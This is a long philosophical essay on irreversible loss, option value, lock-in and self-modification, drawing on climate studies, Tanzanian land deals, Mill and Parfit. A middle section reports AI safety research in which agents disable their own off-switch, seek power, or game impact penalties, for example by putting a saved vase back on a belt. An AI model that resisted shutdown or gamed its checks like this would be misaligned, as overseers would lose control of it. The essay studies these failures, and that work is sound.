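Suppose the council has already read the study and knows that the development will be worth 200 and will destroy the only population of a certain orchid. The council has nothing left to learn, so keeping the option open has no informational value. But building will still eliminate the orchid, and some people will say that this is what they meant by an irreversible loss.

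Sunstein thinks they have a point, which is why he has a second conception of irreversible harm besides option value. It concerns things that are *incommensurable* with money, meaning that people value them in a different way and not just by a different amount. He says that option value does not adequately capture the worry about losing a species of tiger or elephant. But he doesn't think such things are infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect a beach, and they take some precautions for their children but not others.

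An economist could answer that the calculation can include the orchid. Many people would pay to preserve a remote island they will never visit, and economists count this as *existence value*. The council could ask what people would pay to keep the orchid and add that amount to the costs. This seems right, though incomplete, and Sunstein accepts that anyone who has to make such decisions must put at least an implicit price on these goods.

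The price leaves out whether money can replace what is lost. A payment of 60 can repair flood damage that costs the town 60, but no payment can replace the orchid. The people who receive the money may even agree that they are better off overall, although it buys something other than what they lost. Option value helps a council decide when to act, but a council that waits, learns everything and makes the right choice may still destroy something unique.

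According to Sunstein, the option-value conception best fits climate change, and the uniqueness conception fits the extinction of species. He admits that uniqueness is hard to put into practice because it does not point to any particular policy. Westeren goes further and argues that climate policy should prioritize preserving things whose value is irreplaceable.

It is hard to know which things are irreplaceable. Westeren long believed that Hopkins's poplars had stood at a place where only stumps remained, but they had really stood further upstream. After many walks past the stumps, they had come to matter to him anyway, and he would feel their loss. Nobody could have predicted that from a survey of the riverbank. If a personal attachment like this is enough to make something irreplaceable, nearly every large act will destroy something irreplaceable to somebody, and a rule about such acts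 would need another way to decide which losses should count.

### Does option value misdescribe the problem?

The economist Jonathan Aldred raises a more basic objection in *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle* (2012), where he argues that the option value argument misrepresents both uncertainty and irreversibility. He would start from John Maynard Keynes's concept of uncertainty, in which people have no sound basis for assigning probabilities, and he interprets irreversibility as incommensurability.

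The complaint about uncertainty matters in the forest example because every later figure relied on the initial chance of one half. For a new kind of technology, or the settlement of another star system, that probability might be little more than a guess. Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner similarly argue in *Uncertainty and decision making in climate change economics* that uncertainty about the climate is not readily expressed as probabilities, and that this may limit how useful it is to calculate expected values.

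The case for waiting often requires much less than an exact probability. When the development is final, the council should wait if the chance of the bad outcome is more than one in six. A council that can't say whether the chance is 30% or 70% still knows that it is above one in six. Even with no probabilities at all, the council can compare its possible regrets. If it waits and the news is good, it misses out on 10, whereas if it develops and the news is bad, it ends up with −50 instead of 0. A council that wants to keep its largest possible regret small will therefore wait. If it can undo the development at a cost *c* below 60, its regret from developing before bad news is *c* − 10, which exceeds 10 when *c* is more than 20, the same dividing line as before.

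This reply works less well when people cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone weigh them. It also doesn't help someone who expects never to learn more. Deep and permanent ignorance might be a reason to leave the forest alone for good, but that reason doesn't depend on the council being able to use what it learns.

Aldred's criticism about irreversibility is hard to resist, and it comes close to Sunstein's second conception. A defender of option value can accept it and make the narrower claim that the calculation shows whether to wait, given a view from elsewhere of how bad each outcome would be. In *Justifying precautionary policies*, Aldred (2013) argues that a flexible combination of uncertainty and incommensurability can justify precaution, so that more of one makes up for less of the other. The orchid might then deserve protection even though the council knows exactly what will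 happen to it, and a forest with nothing unique in it might deserve a delay because nobody yet knows what clearing it would do.

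## How can the degree of foreclosure be measured?

The council with the forest could lose only one option, so it just had to ask what that option was worth. An act that affects the long-run future may remove some options and leave others, so a rule about such acts must distinguish large losses from small ones. Computer scientists, climate scientists and economists have all proposed measures, but these give conflicting results even in very simple cases.

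Suppose a society is in a starting situation, S, and could go on to any of six long-run futures. At first all six are equally likely. The society is considering three acts:

- Act X makes it impossible to return to S, but people can still reach all six futures.
- Act Z makes it impossible to return to S and leaves only the first future.
- Act W puts a small group of rulers in charge, and nobody else can remove them. The rulers could restore S or bring about any of the six futures, but there is a 99% chance that they will choose the first. The other five futures share the remaining 1% equally.

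X removes little except the old state, much like having a wisdom tooth out. Most people would call Z much worse. They would probably disagree with each other about W, and the measures also give different results for it.

| Measure | Act X | Act Z | Act W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is S lost? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of the seven situations lost | 1/7 | 6/7 | 0 |
| Average loss across random goals | 0.018 | 0.375 | 0 for the rulers, 0.375 for everyone else |
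| Uncertainty lost, out of 2.58 bits | 0 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| Share of acceptable plans lost | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |

### Which situations can people still reach?

The simplest test is whether anyone can restore S, and by that test X and Z are equally bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* why this test is too crude for AI systems. They wanted software agents to finish a task without needless damage, such as carrying a box across a room without breaking vases, even if nobody had listed every kind of damage in advance. An agent penalized for making its starting situation unreachable gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so once it has broken the first, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest. Likewise, a society that had already done X would have no reason under this test to avoid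 Z.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, covers every situation and not just the starting one. Let R(*a*; *s*) be how easily an agent in situation *a* can get to situation *s*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The loss from an act is the average, over all situations *s*, of

max(R(*b*; *s*) − R(*c*; *s*), 0),

where *c* is the situation after the act and *b* is a baseline, such as the situation that would have existed without it. If S and the six futures are the only situations that count, X loses one of seven and Z loses six of seven. W loses none.

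Krakovna and colleagues compared the two penalties in a *gridworld*, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. A box stood between the agent and its goal. The agent could take a short path that pushed the box into a corner for good, or a longer one that left the box movable. Neither path allowed an exact return to the start, because an agent that pushed the box back would end up on the wrong side of it. The cruder penalty was therefore the same for both paths, and the agent took the short one. With relative reachability, the agent performed nearly as well as possible.

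The measure can also take account of acts that are only hard to reverse. If a situation is *N* steps away, its reachability is γ^*N*, where γ is a number no greater than 1. When γ is 1, a situation counts in full however many steps away it is, so only strict impossibility counts as a loss. When γ is 0.99, a situation 100 steps away scores 0.37. If each step is a year, damage that takes 3,000 years to repair then scores almost the same as damage that nobody can ever repair. With γ at 0.9999, the repaired state would still score 0.74. Choosing γ therefore means choosing a timescale, and anyone who expects the long reflection to last tens of thousands of years should set it very close to 1. The measure considers only the number of steps, so, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, a situation one step away counts as close even if taking that step would be ruinous.

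Gains don't cancel losses in this formula. Suppose Z also opened six new futures. People could reach seven situations before the act and seven after it, so a simple count would show no change. *Empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future, has this weakness. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy a vase and put something else in its place without losing empowerment. Relative reachability would still record the loss of six situations, now out of thirteen. In Doorn's example of the dam across the North Sea, it would count the lost livelihoods and ignore the new ones. Someone who thinks the new livelihoods are fair compensation would want a net figure instead.

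The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting situation, an agent has a reason to stop irreversible changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer couldn't eat it. Comparing the world with and without the act, as the definition of foreclosure does, removes this incentive but can create another. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put it back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, but they admit that this can also go wrong. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless by comparison. For a launch or a new constitution, the baseline would be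 a forecast of what happens otherwise, and the two sides may not agree on one.

### Which goals can people still achieve?

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure changes in what an agent could achieve, because two situations can differ in ways that don't matter to anyone's plans. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, starts with a list of goals besides the agent's main one. For each goal, it compares how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences. They argue that an agent that stays able to pursue many unrelated goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody yet knows which goal that is. Supporters of the long reflection make a similar argument about humanity.

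Suppose each goal gives each of the seven situations a random score between 0 and 1, and a society with that goal heads for the highest-scoring situation it can reach. The best of *n* random scores averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the society can expect 7/8 with all seven situations open, 6/7 after X, and 1/2 after Z. X therefore lowers the expected score by 0.018 and Z lowers it by 0.375. Z is about 21 times as bad as X by this measure, but only six times as bad by relative reachability. The ratio is larger here because losing an option matters more when fewer remain, and a society with only one must accept it whatever its score.

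Turner and colleagues used random goals too, and found that as few as five were enough to make a gridworld agent avoid side effects. But the simplest version of their method did not stop an agent from disabling its own off-switch, because most of the effect came a step later. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent never finished its task.

The penalty in *Conservative Agency* covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that people have shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. This is too broad for a measure of foreclosure, because an act that opened six futures and closed none would get a high score. But it does account for the fact that one party's gain can be another's loss. A companion paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), proves that, under certain conditions, keeping options open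 tends to increase an agent's power. A rule requiring each government to preserve its own options might therefore encourage governments to take options from one another.

These are early proposals, and nobody has used them to assess a decision about humanity's future. Krakovna and colleagues say that computing relative reachability exactly is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a sample of representative situations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to agents built on language models. It replaces the list of goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and strengthens or relaxes the penalty depending on how often the agent does something undesirable. This suits an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, but it would help much less with an act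 that a society can perform only once, because the method relies on mistakes to find the right level of caution.

### Rulers who could change course but won't

*AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on the long-run effects of artificial general intelligence, defines lock-in in terms of probabilities. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterward, with far fewer possibilities having a non-trivial probability. The paper's definition of *global value lock-in* applies this to the values of everyone who holds power.

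The definition has no formula, but *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty, fits it well. If the possible futures have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*). One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and six equally likely futures have log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. X leaves this unchanged, since S was never one of the long-run futures. Z reduces it to 0. W reduces it to about 0.10, with about 0.01 bits from the favoured future and 0.09 from the other five combined. By this measure W is nearly as bad as Z, though it removes none of the rulers' options.

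MacAskill thinks a definition of lock-in should include cases like W. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects to defining lock-in as a society's inability to escape its present state, because this leaves out powerful people who could change their minds but will keep shaping society in the same way indefinitely. He regards this as one of the central cases. His example is a world dictator who might later give up power or think hard about his values, so the future is still open in that sense. But dictators often want to keep their power, and a dictator never has to defend his views against anyone who disagrees. MacAskill accepts as a drawback that the definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman draws no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects, because "notable" and "significantly" have no exact meaning.

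Entropy alone is a poor measure of foreclosure because it can fall without any loss of options. W may make one outcome easy to predict without foreclosing the others. People have many options they will almost certainly never use, such as a happily married couple's option to divorce. If a survey found that nearly everyone already preferred the first future, the entropy might drop from 2.58 bits to 0.10, though everyone would have the same options as before. The long reflection is supposed to end with people largely agreeing on what to aim for, so if it succeeded, it would score about as badly as W.

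W does foreclose options for the people who aren't rulers. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) defines a person's *menu* as the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her own preferences while everyone else's stay the same. Under a dictatorship, the dictator's menu contains every outcome and everyone else's contains only one. After W, a subject who came to prefer the fourth future would have no way to get it. One voter in a landslide election couldn't change the result either, so it helps to consider groups too. If enough voters changed their minds, they could elect someone else, but all the subjects in W together could not overrule the rulers. Pols and Romijn's example of laws against gay people has the same structure.

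We can measure the subjects' loss by their expected score on the random goals. People with no say in which future comes about can expect an average score of 1/2, whatever the probabilities are. When the subjects could choose together, they could expect 7/8, so W lowers their expected score by 0.375, the same as Z. The loss would be the same if the rulers were equally likely to choose any of the six futures. The rulers' 99% commitment to one future adds to the lock-in but not to the subjects' loss, because the subjects lost their say when the rulers took charge.

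Any estimate of lock-in depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. Hanson doubts such forecasts in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. MacAskill had suggested in an earlier book that AI systems could in principle live forever and so preserve their values indefinitely. Hanson replies that firms, clubs, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Small chances of change also add up over long periods. If rulers have a 1% chance of changing course each century, the chance that they never do so in 10,000 years is only 37%. MacAskill answers that rulers could use each period in power to make the next one more secure, in which case the chance of change would fall. There have been no immortal rulers, so neither writer has much evidence about them.

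### Forty-five plans for the sea

The most complete application so far comes from climate science. In *Lost options commitment* (2024), Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues measure how the next few decades of emissions would limit what later generations can do. They drew up 45 long-term plans by combining three speeds of cutting emissions, three levels of carbon dioxide removal and five levels of *solar radiation modification*, which means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The five levels are none, weak and short, weak and long, strong and short, and strong and long. A plan counts as lost if it would let the sea rise more than 3 metres above its pre-industrial level at any time in the next 2,000 years. The *commitment level* is the percentage of the 45 plans that are lost. If the six futures in the earlier example were plans that all met their target at first,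 X and W would lose none of them and Z would lose five.

Martínez Montero and colleagues used a simplified climate model to calculate the commitment level every ten years from 2020 to 2100 for several emissions scenarios. In a scenario with very high emissions, more than half of the plans are lost by 2050. In a low-emissions scenario, every plan is available by 2090, partly because people start removing carbon dioxide in about 2075. Lost options can therefore become available again, so a high commitment level in one decade does not show that any option is permanently lost.

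The moderate scenario, SSP2-4.5, shows how a percentage can mislead. Most of the plans still work in 2050, but all of these rely on removing carbon dioxide or on reflecting sunlight for the whole 2,000 years. Nine of the 45 plans need neither. Losing all nine adds only 20 percentage points to the commitment level, but it means later generations can no longer protect their coasts just by ending emissions.

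Martínez Montero and colleagues give every plan equal weight, and suggest that future users could weight plans by cost, feasibility or risk. Their sensitivity tests show that equal weighting can also count the same plan more than once. In the low-emissions scenario, emissions have already ended by 2100, so the three speeds of cutting them amount to the same plan, and a sunlight programme that lasts only until emissions end is the same as no programme. For a limit of about 1 metre, 27 of the 45 plans (60%) fail. If each group of duplicates counts once, three of nine plans (33%) fail, even though the climate is the same.

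### What counts as one option?

Economists who study freedom of choice met this problem much earlier. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three seemingly harmless assumptions. First, all sets with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none. Second, two options offer more freedom than either alone. Third, adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom. They proved that anyone who accepts all three must rank sets only by the number of options.

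The proof is easy to follow for sets of two. By the first assumption, {*a*} and {*c*} are equal, so adding *b* to both makes {*a*, *b*} equal to {*b*, *c*}. {*b*} and {*d*} are also equal, so adding *c* to both makes {*b*, *c*} equal to {*c*, *d*}. So {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} are equal, whatever the four options are. In Pattanaik and Xu's example, a choice between a blue car and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between a red car and a train. They regarded this as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

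The same thing can happen with the six futures. Suppose the first five differ only in their national anthem, and in the sixth people live entirely differently. Relative reachability assigns a loss of 4/7 to an act that removes four of the first five and only 1/7 to an act that removes the sixth, even though removing the sixth seems to be the greater loss.

A natural repair is to give more credit to options that differ more from the rest. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) shows that this is harder than it sounds. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and two conditions hold. First, when two sets of options offer equal freedom, a new option adds more freedom to the set whose nearest member is further from it. Second, when one set already offers more freedom, it still does after the new option is added to both, as long as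 the new option is at least as far from that set as from the other.

The sets {1} and {4} offer equal freedom. The three-week holiday is further from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. Adding the two-week holiday to both keeps that ranking, because it is one week from the nearest member of each, so {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3, 4}. Adding the same holidays in the opposite order reverses the result. The two-week holiday is further from 4 than from 1, so {2, 4} offers more than {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday to both then makes {2, 3, 4} offer more than {1, 2, 3}. Van Hees finds that several other ways of measuring distance from a set lead to similar contradictions. Diversity could still be relevant to freedom. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) proposes measuring freedom by the diversity and value of options together, but any such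 measure has to give up at least one of the assumptions that van Hees combined.

Basteck and Lojkine count two outcomes as one for a person if she would be indifferent between them under any preferences she might have. This would merge outcomes that differ only in their anthem if nobody could ever care about anthems. The method works well for markets and elections, where economists can often say which parts of an outcome affect whom. It may merge very few outcomes for distant generations, because nobody knows their values and they might care about anthems. If every difference could matter to somebody, no two outcomes merge and the measure goes back to counting them all.

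Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each situation a weight. This helps, but it ignores that one option can replace another. Suppose S has a weight of 1/3, the sixth future has 1/3, and the five anthem futures share 1/3 equally. Removing four anthem futures then lowers the total by 4/15, nearly as much as removing the sixth future. Yet the remaining anthem future would suit most people just as well as all five.

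Measuring goals avoids this problem if the goals treat the five anthem futures alike. There are then only three distinct situations, and a society can expect an average score of 3/4 before it acts.

| What the act removes | Average loss if goals treat all seven situations separately | Average loss if goals treat the anthem futures alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four of the anthem futures | 0.125 | 0 |
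| The sixth future | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| S and all but the first future (act Z) | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The ranking of the two smaller losses depends on the list of goals, and people who disagree about what matters will choose different lists. But Z ranks worst on both lists. A rule that has to work before people know what they value could therefore be limited to acts that score badly on every plausible list, which would exclude cases like the anthems.

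## Whose options are closed, and does self-modification close only one's own?

In act W, the rulers kept all their options, while everyone else lost their say over the future. Pols and Romijn, who hold that a change is always irreversible *for* someone, describe a similar split in two Tanzanian biofuel projects. The foreign companies running them held 99-year leases and grew jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds.

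### Two plantations in Tanzania

In Kisarawe District, the British company Sun Biofuels took over land for a plantation of nearly 2,000 hectares and destroyed a swamp that gave the villagers water in the dry months. The walk to fetch water had taken 15 to 30 minutes, and afterwards it could be 10 kilometres. The plantation's wages were too low to buy the food people had grown before, and nobody could work there full time and also farm. The company also closed an ancestral burial ground to the public. It went bankrupt after five years, but without the land and the water the villagers couldn't return to their old way of life.

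In the coastal district of Kilwa, the Dutch company Bioshape, which also went bankrupt, persuaded villagers to give up about 34,500 hectares. It paid $12 a hectare for a 99-year lease, and the district government took 60% of that, which left the villagers less than five cents per hectare per year. They didn't know that the land would belong to the state permanently once the lease ended.

Other people could still have reversed some of these losses.

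| What the villagers lost | Why they couldn't get it back | Who could have restored it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The swamp | They couldn't afford earth-moving machinery | A company or government with the machinery |
| Rights to the land | Tanzania had no legal procedure for returning land from the state to a village | Parliament, by changing the law |
| Access to the burial ground | The company controlled the site | The company, which partly relented after campaigners and journalists took up the case |
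| Woodland | Forest regrows slowly | Nobody quickly, though a government could have replanted it |

The investors and managers recovered much more easily. Bioshape's foreign managers found other jobs before the bankruptcy took effect, and a Dutch court procedure released its wealthy investors from their debts. Pols and Romijn relied mainly on other researchers' surveys and reports, and they admit that their scoring of the harms is partly subjective. Still, it is hard to dispute that the business's failure was a setback for the investors and managers but a permanent loss for the other group.

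They connect the case to the political theorist Iris Marion Young's observation that the people with the most to gain from changing an unjust system often can't change it, while those with the power to change it have the strongest reasons to leave it alone. So if someone defends a large act by saying that a government could always undo it, it is fair to ask why the government would want to.

### Giving up one's own options

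The villagers' loss seems worse than that of a farmer who knowingly sells his own land and regrets it. Most people accept that we may give up our own options but need a justification for removing someone else's. Pols and Romijn hold that no policy should go ahead if it would irreversibly harm a community, but allow that a community's informed consent can justify a lasting loss. There was little informed consent in Kisarawe, where district officials had falsified papers to show that the villagers agreed. According to villagers, Sun also told each village that another had already accepted its terms. Even informed consent would have come only from people alive at the time, but the leases also bind their grandchildren.

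John Stuart Mill gives the classic statement of the asymmetry in *On Liberty* (1859). He thinks people are answerable to society for acts that damage the interests of others, but not for acts that concern only their own. He does not think society should prevent every such loss, however. When someone wins a post in a competitive examination, the other candidates lose out, but he thinks society should interfere only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

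Mill also thinks there is a limit to what people may do with their own options. He says the law is right to treat a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void. His usual reason for leaving people alone is that a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. But after a man sells himself, he is never again free to choose, so his staying is no evidence that slavery suits him.

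John Locke had reached the same conclusion with a different argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argues that nobody can give away more power than he has, so a man, who has no power over his own life, can't give that power to a master. This argument is about transferring power to someone else, while Mill's could also cover a man who gives up his future freedom without anyone receiving it.

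Mill says that his reasons apply far beyond slavery, but that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom, as when they take a job. He thinks people should have some way to leave almost any agreement that isn't about money. The Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt had proposed that contracts for personal services should lapse after a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage at will. Mill finds this too simple, because a man who has led others to build their plans around him, or who has had children, owes them something, even if this should make little difference to his legal right to leave.

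### The nobleman and his older self

The asymmetry depends on our being able to tell whose options are whose. Derek Parfit's case of a nineteenth-century Russian, quoted at length in *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989), puts this in doubt. A young socialist will inherit large estates in a few years and wants the peasants to have them, but he expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks for her consent, and she refuses.

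Parfit thinks she is right. On his view, a person's identity over time consists in psychological links such as memories and traits of character, and these can weaken until it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, so the later one can't release her from it.

Beck replies that the argument also works against the young man. If the older man is a different self, the young man has signed away somebody else's inheritance, and Parfit himself holds that one self's promise can't bind another. The wife has aged too, so her promise may also have weakened. Beck's first point is stronger. It means that either the two men are the same person, and the older man should be able to release his wife from her promise, or they are different people, and the young man had no right to give away the land.

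People often put milder pressure on their later selves. The Prindle Institute (2022) compares the nobleman with Bill Gates, who has publicly pledged to give away his fortune, partly, the comparison suggests, to make it harder for his future self to back out. Gates could still do so if he accepted the embarrassment, whereas the nobleman needs someone else's permission. Neither man has tried to stop himself from ever wanting to change his mind.

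### Changing what one will want

People can already change their own preferences a little, by choosing different friends, meditating, or taking drugs. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, whose minds would be code or numbers that someone could edit, but advances in neuroscience might make it possible for biological people too. He imagines a religious believer who makes her faith immune to evidence, and a political extremist who proves his loyalty by making it irrevocable.

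Some of these changes would leave a person unwilling to reverse them. In one of MacAskill's examples, a person chooses to want to obey a particular religious teacher and to want to keep that preference. Suppose that the editing software still works and a technician would reverse the change for free whenever she asked. She could go back, but she won't ask, because she now wants never to go back. An unshakeable belief has much the same effect, even without a preference for keeping it. Someone who is certain that her religion is true will think that removing that certainty would make her wrong.

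By the definition used so far, Clara still has the option of reversing the change, since she could reverse it if she wanted to. Basteck and Lojkine's menus, which list what a person could get if her preferences changed, would also show no loss. But Clara has ruled out a change in her preferences.

The happily married couple keep their option to divorce more fully than Clara keeps her option to disobey her teacher. They would divorce if the marriage became miserable, but she would still want to obey him if he turned out to be a fraud. An option seems to survive in a useful sense only if good reasons could lead the person to take it.

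In the forest example, the value of the change to Clara depends on whether she would later undo it, even if the technician's offer stays the same. Suppose that, by her standards before the change, her devotion is equally likely to turn out to be worth 50 or −60. If she would undo it for free after bad news, the change is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 0 = 25 to her. If she would never undo it, the change is worth ½ × 50 − ½ × 60 = −5.

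Self-protection is not suspicious in itself. Most people who value honesty also want to go on valuing it, and a recovering alcoholic might gladly remove her craving permanently. These people can usually still learn that they were mistaken, whereas Clara can't, at least about her teacher. A change that left Clara able to respond to evidence about him would be closer to an ordinary commitment.

### Has Clara wronged anyone?

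Mill's argument about slavery is a reason to doubt that the asymmetry protects Clara's choice, even though she agreed to the change and is content with it. Her continued obedience looks like a voluntary choice, repeated every day, but it is no longer evidence that obeying is good for her, because she would make the same choice even if obeying were ruining her life.

Mill's remedy, however, is hard to apply to Clara's case. Courts can refuse to enforce a slave contract, but Clara's preference doesn't depend on enforcement. To protect her, the state would have to stop her beforehand or impose conditions on the change, which would interfere with her liberty much more than declining to enforce a contract.

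Parfit (1984) gives another reason for concern in *Reasons and Persons*. He considers a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. He argues that the boy need not be irrational, because the boy's links to the man he will become are weak, but that the boy is acting wrongly. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who can't vote or defend themselves, and says we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

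This suggests that a drastic self-modification is harder to defend as a private matter than a small one, because it leaves weaker links between the person who chooses it and the person who lives with the result. But Parfit's comparison fits Clara awkwardly, because her older self will thank her, whereas the boy's will suffer and may resent him. The woman who would have outgrown her devotion will never exist, so she can't object.

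### What a saved copy changes

If Clara is a digital person, she can store a copy of herself before the change. The copy preserves the information, as a photograph of the novelist's manuscript would have done, but it doesn't give Clara a reason to restore her old self after the change. If only she can authorise the restoration, the copy may never be used.

She could leave the decision to a friend, who would restore the old version if the teacher proved to be a fraud. The friend would then be in the position of the nobleman's wife, acting for an earlier self against the wishes of the present one. With a copy, the friend could at least ask the earlier Clara what she thinks of the new evidence. But replacing the present Clara with the copy would erase someone who wants to carry on as she is, along with everything she has learned and the friendships she has made since.

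A time limit would avoid some of this. If the change lapsed after a year, Clara would keep her memories of that year and regain her old capacity to judge it, and she could then choose whether to repeat it. This resembles Humboldt's limit on service contracts. The modified Clara would want to switch off the timer, so it would have to be somewhere she couldn't reach.

Saved copies can also make a change harder to reverse. MacAskill describes a world power that wants an AI system to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The power stores copies of the system in several places and occasionally reloads the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. If Clara saved a copy made just *after* the change and corrected herself against it every year, she would prevent even the gradual drift through which people often outgrow their convictions. Whether a saved copy makes her change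 easier or harder to reverse therefore depends on which version it is and who may use it.

### When a private change reaches other people

Clara has also removed an option from other people, because nobody can now talk her out of obeying the teacher. This loss is small if she is a private citizen, though perhaps not for her children, and it would be large if she ruled a country. The subjects in act W can't overrule their rulers, but they might still persuade them. If the rulers made their own values unchangeable, the subjects would lose that chance too.

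MacAskill worries most about self-modification by people who will hold power for an extremely long time. He thinks death naturally limits how long any set of values lasts, and that technology may remove this limit. A king who makes himself immune to argument today will eventually die, but a ruler who never ages, or who runs on a computer, might keep the same values for as long as he holds power.

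Ordinary people could have a similar effect if enough of them made the same change. MacAskill suggests that communities might strongly pressure their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views that most people there find unacceptable. Suppose a community of 101 people decides by majority vote, so a reform needs 51 votes. If 20 people make themselves permanently unable to support a certain reform, its supporters need 63% of the rest. If 40 people do so, they need 84%, and if 50 do so, they need everyone. If a 51st person joins them, the reform can't pass as long as all 51 live there and vote. That person alters only her own mind, but she closes the option for the 50 people who could still have supported the reform.

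Social pressure also weakens the claim that each of the 51 consented. A person who makes the change so that her neighbours won't suspect her of disloyalty is in something like the position of a Tanzanian village that heard the next village had already signed. And if she later wanted to leave the group, she couldn't go along in public and keep her doubts to herself, the way dissenters have long done.

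A rule about large acts could therefore exempt most self-modification and still cover cases like these. It would need to depend on how much power the person has, how long she is likely to hold it, and how many others are making the same change. A legislature might reasonably require its members to remain open to persuasion while leaving everyone else free to make themselves harder to persuade.

### People who cannot consent

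Children can't consent to most of what their parents do to them. Mill complains that people treat a man's children almost as though they were literally part of him, and so mistake his power over them for his own liberty. He wants the state to require that every child be educated, but not to run most of the schools, because he fears it would mould people to be alike. He thinks it should set examinations instead, and that on disputed questions these should test only whether pupils know who holds which opinion and why.

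The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this concern an influential form with his idea of *rights-in-trust*, which, as Westeren explains, belong to people who can't exercise them yet. Others can violate such a right in advance. For example, a doctor who sterilised a healthy baby girl would take away a choice she couldn't have made for many years. Feinberg says children have a right to an "open future", in which they can form their own idea of a good life and pursue it.

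No upbringing can keep every option open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably never be an Olympic gymnast, but if her parents keep her from specialising, she may not excel at anything. Parents who want to give a child an open future have to decide which options matter.

Westeren extends Feinberg's idea to people who are not yet born, arguing that we hold their rights in trust too. We can wrong them by leaving them too few options, or by shaping their values so that they want what we chose for them. An obvious objection is Parfit's *non-identity problem*. Large policies affect who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who later live with the results of a wasteful policy would not have existed without it, and they can hardly say that it made them worse off.

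Westeren replies that the rights belong to whoever comes to occupy a certain position. We don't know who will be alive in 2200, but we know that somebody will be and that they will want to run their own lives. Such a person could say to us, "You knew someone like me would come along." The same reply may help with Clara. The woman who would have lost her faith never comes into being, but somebody will be living Clara's life in forty years, and Clara knew that this person would have an interest in being able to reconsider. This person's complaint is weaker than a stranger's, since Clara has some right to shape her own life.

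### Which options are they owed?

Zwarthoed's *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* sets out the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of the options people need for an autonomous life, meaning one they largely shape themselves. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food and water to live out his life but can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat or sleep. He also imagines a woman on a small island who is hunted by a fierce animal and has to make every choice with a view to staying alive. Neither has an *adequate range* of options, which must include both important and minor choices and must not leave people with only one way to protect the life they have.

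The range must also have variety. Raz's test is whether the options would let someone exercise all the capacities that people have a natural drive to use, such as moving about, imagining things and caring for others, and also let her leave any of them undeveloped. This avoids counting a red car and a blue car as two options. It also gives parents some guidance, since the violinist needs options beyond the violin but not every possible career.

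Zwarthoed applies the test to a world described by the political philosopher Brian Barry, in which people walk on artificial grass among plastic trees while electronic birds sing. They have never known anything else and are perfectly happy. If we owe later generations only satisfied preferences, we could let every wild species die out as long as we made sure nobody missed them. Zwarthoed thinks this would be wrong because living things engage human capacities in ways that artificial ones may not.

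Her evidence for this is limited. In one study, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing indoors, but she accepts that designers might reproduce whatever caused the effect. Her more interesting suggestion, that people benefit from encountering something complex that nobody designed, is plausible, though she offers it as speculation. Raz's test seems better at identifying lives that are far too narrow than at comparing rich environments.

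She also asks whether we could fell the trees and leave later generations a seed bank, which would let them bring back forests. But people who had never seen a tree might not think it worth the effort, so she doubts that the seeds would give them the same option as living trees. Like Clara's saved copy, a seed bank preserves the means of going back but not the wish to.

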